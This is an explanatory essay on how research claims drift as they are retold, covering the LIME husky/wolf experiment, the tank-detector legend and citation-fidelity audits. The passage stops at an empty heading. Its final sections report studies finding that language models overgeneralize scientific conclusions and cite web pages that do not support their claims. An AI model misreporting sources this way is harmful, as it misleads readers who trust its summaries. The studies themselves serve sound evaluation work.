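The paper describes the model inconsistently. A few paragraphs after introducing the logistic regression, Ribeiro and colleagues refer to what "the neural network was using". This is defensible, since a logistic regression on top of a network's features is in effect a network with only a new last layer. But the features came from an early layer, where the numbers mostly represent edges and patches of colour. With those features and 20 pictures, the classifier had little chance of learning what a wolf looks like, so its reliance on snow is much less surprising than it would be in a fully trained deep network.

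### What 27 students and one planted flaw can show

The experiment is good evidence that the explanations drew students' attention to the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues report only totals, but two students did not mention snow at the end, so at most two dropped it from their answers, while 13 to 15 added it. If students had been equally likely to change their answers in either direction, a split this uneven would occur at most about 0.2% of the time. The evidence that the explanations reduced trust is weaker. Seven to ten students stopped trusting the classifier and up to three started, and a split that uneven would occur by chance between 2% and 9% of the time.

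The experiment also had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without LIME's highlights, so some students may have noticed the snow just because they looked again. No group judged a good classifier either, so the highlights might have lowered trust in any classifier. Twelve students had already suspected the snow without the highlights, although they also suggested other patterns.

The experiment can't show how often LIME finds flaws that nobody knows about, because the researchers planted this one. Snow was also an easy case, since it fills a region that LIME can highlight and a person can name. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME's image patches could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture.

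A later study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), compared explanations with a baseline. People learned to predict the answers of a classifier trained on a biased set of husky and wolf pictures, and Grad-CAM and two other methods made them significantly better at it. But none of the methods helped people understand a model's failures on ImageNet. Explanations can probably help people see an obvious shortcut, but they may not help people understand a model's ordinary mistakes.

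### Nine retellings

The story began to change in a 2017 report on a talk by Sameer Singh, one of LIME's three authors. According to the report, published by UCI Applied Innovation at the University of California, Irvine, one of Singh's students built a classifier in a few hours that seemed to work "at first" but was only recognizing snow. Nothing in the report suggests that the classifier was meant to be bad. A shorter UCI notice, *Husky or wolf?* (2017), ends at "at first", before any mention of snow.

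Either Singh or the reporter could have left out the experiment's purpose. "Seemed to work at first" fairly describes what the 27 students saw, so a speaker might tell the story that way to give an audience the same surprise. A listener could easily conclude that the researchers had been surprised too.

*Dogs, Wolves, Data Science, and Why Machines Must Learn Like Humans Do*, a 2017 interview with the data scientist Evgeniy Nikolaychuk, attributes the mistake to "one neural network" and puts the dogs on grass, a detail missing from the original LIME paper. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern checked this version against the paper and concluded that Nikolaychuk had probably misremembered. Gwern's correction restores the fact that the flaw was intentional, but it also calls the classifier a neural network.

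Two companies retell the experiment with the snow behind the huskies instead of the wolves. In Aveni's *Chihuahua or Muffin?*, most of the huskies have snow behind them, so the model learns to associate snow with huskies, and the researchers find this out when they look closer. The consultancy Capgemini describes a model that reached 98% accuracy but kept labelling poodles, dalmatians and bulldogs as huskies, until its builders discovered, to their "collective surprise", that it was using snow and trees. Capgemini's version differs so much from the original that it may come from another source, though the huskies and the snow make this unlikely.

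Researchers have made similar changes. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, present the classifier as the result of "an accidental artifact in the training data". Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, replace the single classifier with "current deep neural networks". *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME* (2020) adds that the classifier did extremely well on its training data but "performed poorly when used in practice". The survey *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) refers to a "trained network" and compares it to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions.

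The most accurate retelling is TAILOR's *Explainable AI*, a handbook entry from a European research project. It mentions the 20 hand-selected images and the 60 further ones, and explains that the choice was intentional. The entry is partly adapted from the survey by Guidotti and colleagues, whose passage on the classifier has none of these details, so whoever wrote the entry must have consulted a better source.

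In this table, bold marks a contradiction with the original.

| Source | Deliberate or discovered | Model | Images | Animal with snow | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Deliberate | Logistic regression on a network's features | 20 for training, 60 more | Wolf | 12 of 27 students, then 25 |
| UCI Applied Innovation | **Discovered** | Classifier | Missing | Wolf | Singh, using LIME |
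| Nikolaychuk | **Accident** | Neural network | Missing | Wolf | Missing |
| Aveni | **Discovered** | Model | Missing | **Husky** | **The researchers** |
| Capgemini | **Discovered** | Model | Missing | **Husky** | **Surprised data scientists** |
| Guidotti and colleagues | **Accident** | Classifier | Missing | Wolf | Missing |
| Samek and Müller | Missing | **Current deep neural networks** | Missing | Missing | Missing |
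| *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME* | **Discovered** | Network | Missing | Missing | **LIME's users, after it failed** |
| *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* | Missing | Network | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| TAILOR | Deliberate | Classifier | 20 for training, 60 more | Wolf | Missing |

Nine hand-picked retellings can't show how common each error is, but none of the nine mentions the 27 students, whose reactions were the experiment's only result. Without the students, the experiment seems to be a study of the classifier, and LIME seems to have uncovered a fault that the researchers had put there.

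The errors are not equally serious. Reversing the snow makes no difference to the lesson, though it is a good sign that the writer didn't open the paper. Calling the model a neural network is a small error that the paper itself encourages. Presenting the flaw as a discovery is the one that matters, because it could persuade a reader that LIME has a record of finding unknown faults. An accurate version needn't be any longer:

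Researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the photos. After seeing LIME's explanations, the number of students who suspected the classifier was using snow rose from 12 to 25 out of 27.

### Two attempts to test the story

Even people who read the original closely can overlook the students' role in it. *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, a bachelor's thesis (Van Busschbach, 2023), repeated the experiment without human subjects and described it as a test of how well LIME works. The new classifier learned from the raw pixels of ten wolf and ten husky pictures and got seven of ten test pictures right.

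LIME highlighted snow in two of the three pictures that Van Busschbach explained. In the third, a husky without snow, every patch scored zero. LIME greyed out patches, which never added white to the picture, so the classifier kept classifying it as a husky. The highlighted patches also changed with the random seed, the number of samples and the colour used to blank them out. Van Busschbach concluded that LIME reveals an obvious bias but is too unstable for serious uses. The thesis tests LIME more directly than the original did, and its results are less favourable, but it covers only three pictures and uses a home-made version of the software.

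*LIMEtree* (2020) goes further and questions whether the snow mattered in the famous husky picture. It correctly notes that if software hides a patch of snow by filling it with the patch's average colour, the result is off-white and still looks like snow, so the prediction may hardly change. But the classifier it tested chose among breeds such as Siberian husky, chihuahua and Eskimo dog, while the original chose only between husky and wolf. Whether snow matters depends on the model, and Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen their training pictures to make it matter. The test shows that LIME's output depends on the fill colour, but it is not evidence against the original finding.

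### The tank detector

The popular husky story closely resembles an older one, in which an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network passes every test but then fails on new pictures. Someone realizes that the photographer took all the tank pictures on cloudy days, so the network had only learned to recognize the weather.

Gwern collected versions of the tank story going back to 1992 and found no primary source. Writers who cite a source cite another retelling. The details also conflict. In Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's 1992 version, the tanks were photographed in sunshine, while in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version they were photographed under cloud. In Marvin Minsky's 2011 version, the difference came from how two rolls of film were developed. The Dreyfus brothers' article calls the story a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year omits the word. jefftk,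 in *Detecting Tanks*, also looked for a source and found a 1998 version with the caveat that the story "might be apocryphal".

The tank story most likely began with a question from an audience member. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk about 50 years earlier on a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin had suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern argues that people repeated the suggestion until it was treated as a finding, and then invented a failed test to complete the story.

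That talk may have been about a real tank-recognition project from the early 1960s. Laveen Kanal, who worked on the project, later wrote that it did so well that the army classified the final reports. A report on its preliminary studies describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, so the network probably couldn't have made the mistake in the story. A failed search can't rule out a similar failure elsewhere, especially when some of the records were secret. But nobody has good grounds for presenting the story as fact, as the survey *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2019) does.

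Guidotti and colleagues also tell the tank story as fact, immediately before the husky story, and Nikolaychuk tells the two almost as close together. This may be how the husky story picked up parts of the tank story's plot. Ribeiro and colleagues don't report using their classifier outside the experiment, so the claim that it "performed poorly when used in practice" has no basis in their paper, but it does fit the tank detector. Unlike the tank story, the husky story has an original that anyone can read, so writers could have caught these errors by checking it.

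### Whether the moral holds anyway

Models do learn shortcuts, as a teacher might say in defense of a retelling that gets the details wrong. Samek and Müller describe a winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition that recognized horses partly by a copyright watermark, which the organizers and competitors had overlooked for years. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), one of the papers behind this example, argues that explanations can help people judge whether a model has relied on such a coincidence.

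The false husky story still misleads people about how common and how serious shortcuts are. Real cases are more varied than Samek and Müller suggest when they write that models of this kind "will certainly fail if deployed to the real-world". According to Gwern, the model that relied on the watermark in the horse pictures was of an older type, and a deep network tested on the same pictures used the horse itself. In a 2011 study that Gwern cites, a car recognizer's score fell from 57% to 36% when researchers tested it on another collection of photographs, a large drop but not a complete failure.

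Gwern also argues that serious cases must be uncommon, or people would have plenty of real examples to cite instead of the tank story. This argument is weaker, because companies have little reason to publicize their failures.

The story also exaggerates LIME's contribution. A team that believes LIME uncovered the snow by itself might take an unremarkable LIME report as a sign that their own model has no shortcuts. The experiment doesn't support that inference, because the researchers knew about the snow in advance and nearly half of the students suspected it from the pictures alone.

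Writers who want an example of a flaw that nobody planted can find one in the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Christian from atheist posts in a widely used collection of newsgroup messages, and it got 94% of the test posts right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always atheist ones. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. Other researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not generalize.

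Gwern quotes an example from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose team trained a classifier on photographs of 54 classes of insects in alcohol. Student workers had photographed one class at a time, and different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heatmap showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich's account is informal and gives no figures, but it is firsthand, and in this case the researchers really were surprised.

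## Tracing an error through citations

The retellings of the husky experiment show how a description changes. To find out how often writers misreport a source, researchers sample sentences that cite a paper and check how closely each one matches the paper, a measure called citation fidelity. Most of these studies cover medicine and psychology, so it is safer to apply their methods to interpretability than their error rates.

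### How often citations are wrong

*The problem of miscitation in psychological science* (Cobb, Crumly and colleagues, 2024) checked 3,347 claims in 89 articles from eight top psychology journals against the findings they cited. It judged 81.2% of the claims accurate, while 9.3% left out important nuances and 9.5% mischaracterized the finding. Shortening this to "19% of citations are wrong" combines the last two groups, although a missing nuance won't mislead every reader.

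*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations, defined as any claim that an author supports with a source. It estimated that 16.9% of quotations contained errors (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and that 8.0% contained major errors, in which the source doesn't support the claim at all. In one example, writers made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate had not fallen since the 1980s.

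The reported error rate depends heavily on how researchers count. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported a rate of 25.4%. The later analysis allows for papers that cite the same reference several times, and when Baethge and Jergas recalculated the rate for the 2015 set of studies in this way, it fell to 17.0%. The higher figure from 2015 is therefore weak evidence that medical writers have since become more careful.

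For *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) showed 2,648 researchers a real passage citing their work, and 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate. Only about 2% of the people invited took part, partly because spam filters blocked many of the invitations, and researchers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Authors were fairly tolerant of oversimplification. Of those who said that the citing article oversimplified their work, 43.7% still called the citation appropriate.

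| Study | Who judged | Any fault | Serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb and colleagues | Researchers | 18.8% | 9.5% (mischaracterized) |
| Baethge and Jergas | Researchers, in 46 studies | 16.9% | 8.0% (no support in the source) |
| Wakeling and colleagues | Authors of the cited work | 16.6% | 8.1% (source contradicts the claim or is unrelated) |

The three studies agree closely, but this is partly a coincidence because they define faults differently. Other studies find very different rates. *Cognitive biases and research miscitations* (2025) reports a miscitation rate of 44.8% across more than 1,400 papers. It suggests that even careful authors make mistakes because they remember the gist of a paper but forget its details, or confuse one source with another. Baethge and Jergas estimate that a new study of medical citations could find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

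Error rates vary even more when researchers audit the citations of a single paper, as they would to trace errors about Grad-CAM or LIME. Wakeling and colleagues list audits with error rates from 7.8%, for a guideline on brain-imaging studies, to 98%, for a commentary that criticized a scale for rating medical studies. Nearly all the indirect quotations of the commentary presented it as supporting the scale. Baethge and Jergas excluded single-paper audits because researchers may choose papers they already suspect are misquoted.

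### How citations give a claim authority

A claim can become accepted even if most of the sentences repeating it cite their sources correctly. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied the belief that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that discussed this belief and labelled each of their 675 relevant citations supportive, neutral or critical. A second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all those with their own data.

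Ten papers had data that bore directly on the belief. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported it and received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. The other six weakened or refuted it and received 6%. Greenberg calls this citation bias. Someone who checks each sentence against its source will miss it, because every sentence may be correct. Similarly, a paper could accurately cite Adebayo and colleagues as showing that Grad-CAM passed the sanity checks without mentioning the later objections to those checks.

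Greenberg uses "amplification" to mean citing papers that have no data on the claim, such as reviews. Only 636 supportive citations formed the 220,553 chains of citations supporting the belief, because every new paper that cites a well-connected review adds many chains at once. A single review was part of 63% of the chains.

Some authors also misreported their sources. One study found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and found them in only a few fibres of the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Another paper suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes". A later paper cited this hypothesis as showing that the deposits come first, although there were no new data. Greenberg studied one belief, chosen for its importance to patients, so the study shows how such errors can happen, but not how often they do.

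The best-known case is a five-sentence letter that Porter and Jick published in 1980. According to Becker's editorial in the medical journal BMJ, the letter reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom had received narcotics. In 2017 Leung and colleagues examined all 608 papers that cited it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reports that 72% of them used the letter as evidence that opioid treatment rarely leads to addiction, and 81% didn't mention that the patients were in hospital. The omission matters because many of the later prescriptions were for chronic pain outside hospital.

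Citations of the letter more than doubled when the painkiller OxyContin came onto the market in the mid-1990s. People who wanted to prescribe or sell opioids may have cited it partly to justify what they already believed. The audit cannot separate this motive from the effect of the citations on later readers.

A closer parallel to interpretability is the history of the inverse efficiency score, a formula psychologists use to combine speed and accuracy. It divides a person's average response time by the share of answers they got right. Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026), in *Telephone Games*, found that 19 papers published in 2023 alone cited a 1978 chapter by Townsend and Ashby for such a measure, but the formula isn't in the chapter. Townsend and Ashby used it in their 1983 book "for illustrative purposes" in a discussion of something else.

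The first experimenters to use the formula took it as a suggestion from the 1983 book and counted only the response times for correct answers, a detail the book left open. Later authors named the formula and credited it with correcting for people who trade accuracy for speed, though simulations show it does this badly. Liesefeld and colleagues suspect that each added detail made the score look better tested. They trace part of the confusion to the book's phrase "the ratio of the two", which could refer either to two theoretical quantities or to the measurements standing in for them. Even Townsend repeated the wrong attribution in a later paper.

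### What shared misprints reveal

If many papers give the same wrong page number for a source, their authors probably copied the citation from one another. Simkin and Roychowdhury modeled mathematically how such misprints spread. According to New Scientist's *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters*, they estimated that 78% of all citations to one 1973 paper were copied, including the correct ones. They later estimated that 70% to 90% of citations in physics were copied.

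Gwern takes this as evidence that many authors don't read what they cite, because someone who opened the original would probably have fixed the misprint. That inference seems too strong, since an author might read a paper carefully and then paste the reference from somewhere else to save typing. Shared misprints are good evidence that authors copied references, but only weak evidence that they copied the claims too.

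### Scoring 13 million citations

All the audits so far relied on people to compare sentences, which limits how many they can check. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, used software instead. They started with about 42 million English-language papers in full text and processed them in three steps:

1. Find sentences that report something from one source. The program keeps sentences with a single citation in brackets at the end, and a classifier picks out those that supply background knowledge.
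2. In the cited paper, use a second classifier to find the sentences that state results or conclusions, which make up about 30% of the text.
3. Compare the citing sentence with each of these sentences. A third model scores how far the two give the same information, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (completely the same). Keep the highest score.

The first classifier scored 0.81 on F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and the second scored 0.92. The whole process produced 13,587,728 pairs of sentences, most with scores near 3.5.

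Chen and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how the score changes with each of several factors while the others stay the same.

| Factor | Change in fidelity score |
|---|---|
| Citing paper is in biology, not physics | +0.245 |
| Citing paper is in computer science, not physics | +0.039 |
| Both papers are in the same field | +0.029 |
| Cited paper is open access | +0.024 |
| The two papers share an author | +0.017 |
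| Each extra year between the two papers | −0.007 |
| Each extra mention of the source in the citing paper | −0.016 |
| Each extra 10,000 citations of the cited paper | −0.041 |

Review articles scored higher than journal articles, and journal articles higher than conference papers. Medium-sized teams scored highest. Scores were slightly lower when the first author had a higher H-index (a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has), while the last author's H-index made no clear difference. But the appendix defines seniority as the highest H-index on the team, so it's unclear which measure the regression table uses.

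With over 13 million pairs, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. All the factors together explain only about 5% of the variation in scores. Chen and colleagues regard the higher score for self-citations as a check on their measure, since authors know their own work. But the advantage is only 0.017, and it should be much larger if the score mainly measured accuracy.

### Why a low score is not an error

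Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't correspond directly to miscitation. A correct sentence can score low because it generalizes or combines the source with other work. In one of their examples, which scored 2.817, the citing sentence says that brain scans of the same person vary with things like diet and time of day, while the best match in the cited paper is about differences between scanners. The citing authors may have meant another sentence that the program didn't classify as a result.

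A wrong sentence can also score high. "Guided Grad-CAM passed the sanity checks" differs by one word from the correct "Grad-CAM passed the sanity checks", and a model trained to judge similarity might well miss the difference. The score also can't detect errors that begin in the cited paper. Regehr, a computer scientist, points out in a blog post that what a paper contributes often differs from what it claims. A sentence copied from the caption by Selvaraju and colleagues about where the model "has to look" would match the source very well and still misdescribe Grad-CAM.

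These results are also difficult to apply to interpretability because the program compares citing sentences only with results and conclusions, and discards sentences that the second classifier labels as methods. A sentence about how LIME draws its samples would therefore have no proper match. The study covers claims like "LIME helped students notice the snow" better than descriptions of what LIME calculates.

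### The telephone effect

Chen and colleagues also tested for what they call the telephone effect, in which distortion passes from paper to paper. They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim in an original paper A and matched exactly on field and year of publication. In each pair, paper C also cited an intermediary paper B, which itself cited A, while paper D did not cite B. On average, C's fidelity to A was 0.06 lower than D's, and C tended to score lower when B had scored low.

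A difference of 0.06 is 1.5% of the distance from 1 to 5, too small to notice in a single sentence. It is about the same as the difference the table associates with citing a paper eight or nine years older. It is larger relative to the typical spread in scores that the regression leaves unexplained (0.257), but still small.

The design also provides only partial evidence of causation. Matching rules out differences in field, year and the claim itself, but authors chose for themselves whether to cite an intermediary. Those who cite B may know the subject less well, or may be writing a broader summary that blends A's finding with B's. Either would lower the score even if B had no influence on them. B's and C's scores may also be linked because some claims are hard to paraphrase and everyone scores low on them.

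Citations are also a poor record of what people have read. C may cite B even though its author never read B, and D may rely on an intermediary's description of A without citing the intermediary. Such misclassifications would usually make the measured effect too small. This matters for interpretability because people rarely cite the tutorial or video that taught them a method. The true effect of intermediaries could therefore be larger than 0.06, but this study can't show that.

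### Slips in accounts of this research

Writing about citation errors can contain them too. MIDAS's *Citation Fidelity*, a University of Michigan page about a talk by Chen, gives the number of citation pairs as 30 million, but the paper's figure is about 13 million. The larger number may be a mistake, or Chen may have described a larger, later run. A careful writer would use 13 million when citing the paper and ask Chen about the other number.

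The same page makes a clearer error when it contrasts sentences that report a finding with "background references", because Chen and colleagues selected background citations to find those sentences. It also says the opioid letter became a claim that pain patients faced "no addiction risk at all", but most of the citing papers used it to argue that addiction was rare.

Chen and colleagues write that authors use between 1 in 5 and 1 in 10 citations to support claims that don't fit the cited results. They cite a 2010 study by Todd and colleagues, *One in four citations in marine biology papers is inappropriate*. Chen's range excludes the title's figure but includes the study's total error rate, which Wakeling and colleagues give as 13.6%, so the range may not be a mistake. The "one in four" probably includes ambiguous citations as well. A writer who wants to quote any of these figures needs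 to check what the 2010 study counted.

News reports have misstated other findings. Information for Practice's *‘Lazy’ authors?* reposts a headline from Science saying that "one in six scientific papers" mischaracterize the work they cite. Wakeling and colleagues measured the share of citations that mischaracterize their source, not the share of papers. If one in six citations were wrong at random, over 99% of papers with 34 references would contain at least one error. In its report on the opioid audit, Inverse describes the 1980 letter as being about patients with chronic pain, which is nearly the same mistake the audit exposed.

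### Whether corrections change later citations

Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that later authors will use it. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, looked at three papers that criticize the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know someone is studying them. Of 613 articles that cited these critiques, 468 affirmed the effect, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it. 404 of the articles cited a critique as if it supported the effect.

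Letrud and Hernes suggest that many of these authors hadn't read or understood the critiques. They also acknowledge that a count of citations would miss most readers who were convinced, because those readers would usually stop mentioning the Hawthorne effect. The critiques may have changed many minds even though the published record mostly affirms the effect.

Failed replications often go unmentioned too. Scientific American describes a study of papers in psychology, economics and general science whose results other researchers couldn't reproduce. People continued to cite these papers more than average, and only 12% of the citations made after the failure became public acknowledged it. *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* refers to several studies in biomedicine and psychology that found researchers still citing papers favourably even after retraction.

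Researchers rarely step in when their work is miscited. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, 57% of researchers had come across an inappropriate citation of their work, but only about a fifth of those had ever acted on it, such as by contacting the citing authors or the journal.

In interpretability, researchers have kept misusing t-SNE and UMAP after published warnings, which fits this pattern. A stronger test would randomly sample papers that use a method, from before and after a correction, and compare how often they make the corrected mistake. It would also need a similar method that nobody had corrected as a comparison, because descriptions can improve or get worse for other reasons.

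### Auditing the citations of an interpretability method

None of the citation audits described here sampled interpretability papers in particular. Their rates can't simply be carried over, since error rates differ so much between individual papers, and describing an algorithm is a different task from reporting a medical result. Someone who wants to know how often researchers misdescribe Grad-CAM or LIME has to count. The following procedure combines the methods of the studies above:

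1. Choose one claim, such as what Grad-CAM's weights measure. Write down the correct version and the standard it comes from (the paper, the code or later analysis). Decide in advance what counts as correct, incomplete or wrong.
2. Get a list of all the papers that cite the original, put it in random order, and work down it until 100 papers have made the chosen claim in some form. Take one relevant sentence from each, with the sentences around it. Record how many papers cited the method without making the claim.
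3. Hide the authors, journal, date and other references. Have two people code the sentences separately, without seeing each other's answers.
4. Calculate how well the coders agree before they discuss their differences, and let a third person settle whatever remains.
5. Only then record which surveys, tutorials and other intermediaries each paper cites, and code what those say about the same claim.
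6. Search the wrong sentences for copied wording, and follow each error back to its earliest appearance.

Step 3 hides the references so that a coder who knows a certain survey is wrong won't expect the same error in every paper that cites it. A high percentage of agreement can be misleading when most sentences are correct. If each coder marks 19 of 100 sentences as wrong and they agree on 90, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.68. The medical studies that reported kappa averaged 0.73.

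Suppose the coders judge 19 of 100 sentences to be wrong. The 95% interval is about 12% to 28%, so the audit couldn't show whether people misdescribe this method more or less often than medical authors misreport their sources. With 76 wrong out of 400, the interval would shrink to about 15% to 23%. Comparisons within the sample are weaker still. If 12 of the 40 papers that cite a certain survey misdescribe the method, compared with 7 of the other 60, that is only modest evidence that the survey is connected to the errors.

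Copied wording can be stronger evidence than such a comparison, especially when it includes an odd mistake. Two people who understand a method may describe it correctly in similar words, but they are unlikely to invent the same odd mistake independently. Aveni and Capgemini both put the snow behind the huskies, which is weak evidence of copying because anyone could mix up two animals. A shared false detail with many possible versions, such as the same invented accuracy figure, would be much better evidence. The checker should also look for the mistake in the original paper, because later descriptions may all have copied it from there, as probably happened with the wrong account of ReLU in Grad-CAM. Dates also help, because a survey can't be the source of an error that appeared elsewhere before the survey came out.

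Some chains of citations never reach a source that supports the claim. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* maps thousands of documents that repeat two statistics about farming and water, and calculates how many chains end in a document that either cites nothing for the claim or doesn't make it. An auditor can trace citations by hand for a few incorrect descriptions of interpretability methods. The audit needs a separate category for references that don't exist, which language models sometimes invent.

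Writing to the people involved is also worthwhile. Liesefeld and colleagues asked Townsend, who told them that he and Ashby had never promoted the score as a tested measure and that for a while he hadn't known it was popular. Christie, one of the three authors, had named the score in a master's thesis.

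## Checking a summary written by a language model

A language model's summary of an interpretability method is a secondhand description, and its source is often unclear. The model may have used the paper, a few web pages, or only what it learned in training.

A language model's summary can drop a condition. Draelos and Carin's proof about HiResCAM covers networks that end in one fully connected layer, and a summary that omits this wrongly extends the proof to all networks. The summary can also widen a claim, turning "Grad-CAM passed two tests" into "Grad-CAM is reliable". It can mix versions of a method, for example by giving the SHAP formula from the 2017 paper and then describing the default settings of today's software, which fills in missing features differently. It can also replace the source's wording with the most common wording. Many web pages describe LIME as sampling near the instance,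 so a model might write this even about LIME's default code for tables, which doesn't sample that way.

Researchers have measured widened scope directly, though in summaries of scientific and medical papers. The evidence about blending and borrowed wording is less direct.

### Summaries that claim more than the paper

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most were of abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles. They called a conclusion "generalized" if it left out how many people or things it applied to, described a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, "the drug helped 60% of the patients in the trial" becomes generalized if a summary shortens it to "the drug helps patients."

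Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. The table gives the number of summaries of the same abstracts that contained one.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
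| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made five of the six models tested this way worse. Reducing the randomness of the output to its minimum helped considerably.

These results are easy to misquote, partly because of how Peters and Chin-Yee present them. Their abstract reports that three models overgeneralized "in 26–73% of cases", but these figures are differences between two counts. DeepSeek's 26% is the 46 summaries with generalized conclusions minus the 20 abstracts with them. Peters and Chin-Yee also describe LLaMA 3.3's tendency to generalize as 39 times that of the abstracts. The 39 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of texts with a generalized conclusion divided by the number without. The share of texts with such a conclusion rose less than fivefold, from 20% to at most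 93%. A chatbot that wrote "39 times more likely" would mislead its reader even though it repeated the paper accurately.

The effect also depended on the kind of abstract. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already contained a generalized conclusion. Given the simple request, each of the four older models produced between 83 and 91 summaries with such a conclusion, so there was practically no increase. Machine-learning abstracts usually use the present tense too, so this measure would probably show little change in summaries of them, even if the summaries dropped conditions that mattered.

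Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. But this comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, not the Claude models, whose summaries had stayed closest to the abstracts.

The newest of these models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for the models people use now. Even among the models tested, newer ones did not always generalize less. ChatGPT-4.5 generalized less than ChatGPT-4o, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalized more than Claude 2. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests a reason for the problem. Two leading models interpreted statements without quantities more broadly than their authors may have intended.

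### Whether the cited page supports the claim

Many chatbots now search the web and cite what they find. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models 130 research questions, opened the pages they cited, and had another model judge whether each page supported the claim. These are six of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
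|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and finds a page on the right topic has therefore learned little about whether the claim is right. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that were supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

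The last column probably makes the models look worse than they are. The judge counted a claim as unsupported whenever the judge was unsure. The program also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, though the citation may have been meant for only some of them. Other tests give quite different figures. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, while the best system on another scored only 65% for citation quality.

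An unsupported claim may also have the wrong citation. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of claims had support in a different page cited in the same answer, and some had support in a page that the model had retrieved but not cited. Other claims had no support in any retrieved page and tended to be less factual. These may have come from the model's training, which could also lead a model to describe a method in the most common wording even when the paper it is summarizing words it differently.

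Research agents, which divide the work among several models, add more steps at which a description can change. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. For most steps in three open-source systems, they checked about 200 sentences against the material the step had received. Steps that summarized one document made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in one system and 14.9% in another. In the third system, a step that summarized all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences.

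Summarizing several papers at once is plausibly far riskier than summarizing one, but the systems used different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap. The mistakes include missing citations as well as false statements. In the final reports of Nvidia's AI-Q, the step that assembled the report introduced 84.7% of the errors, and only about 31% of those were statements that its material didn't support. The judge was a model, and it matched the human verdict on 38 of 50 test sentences (76%).

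### References to papers that don't exist

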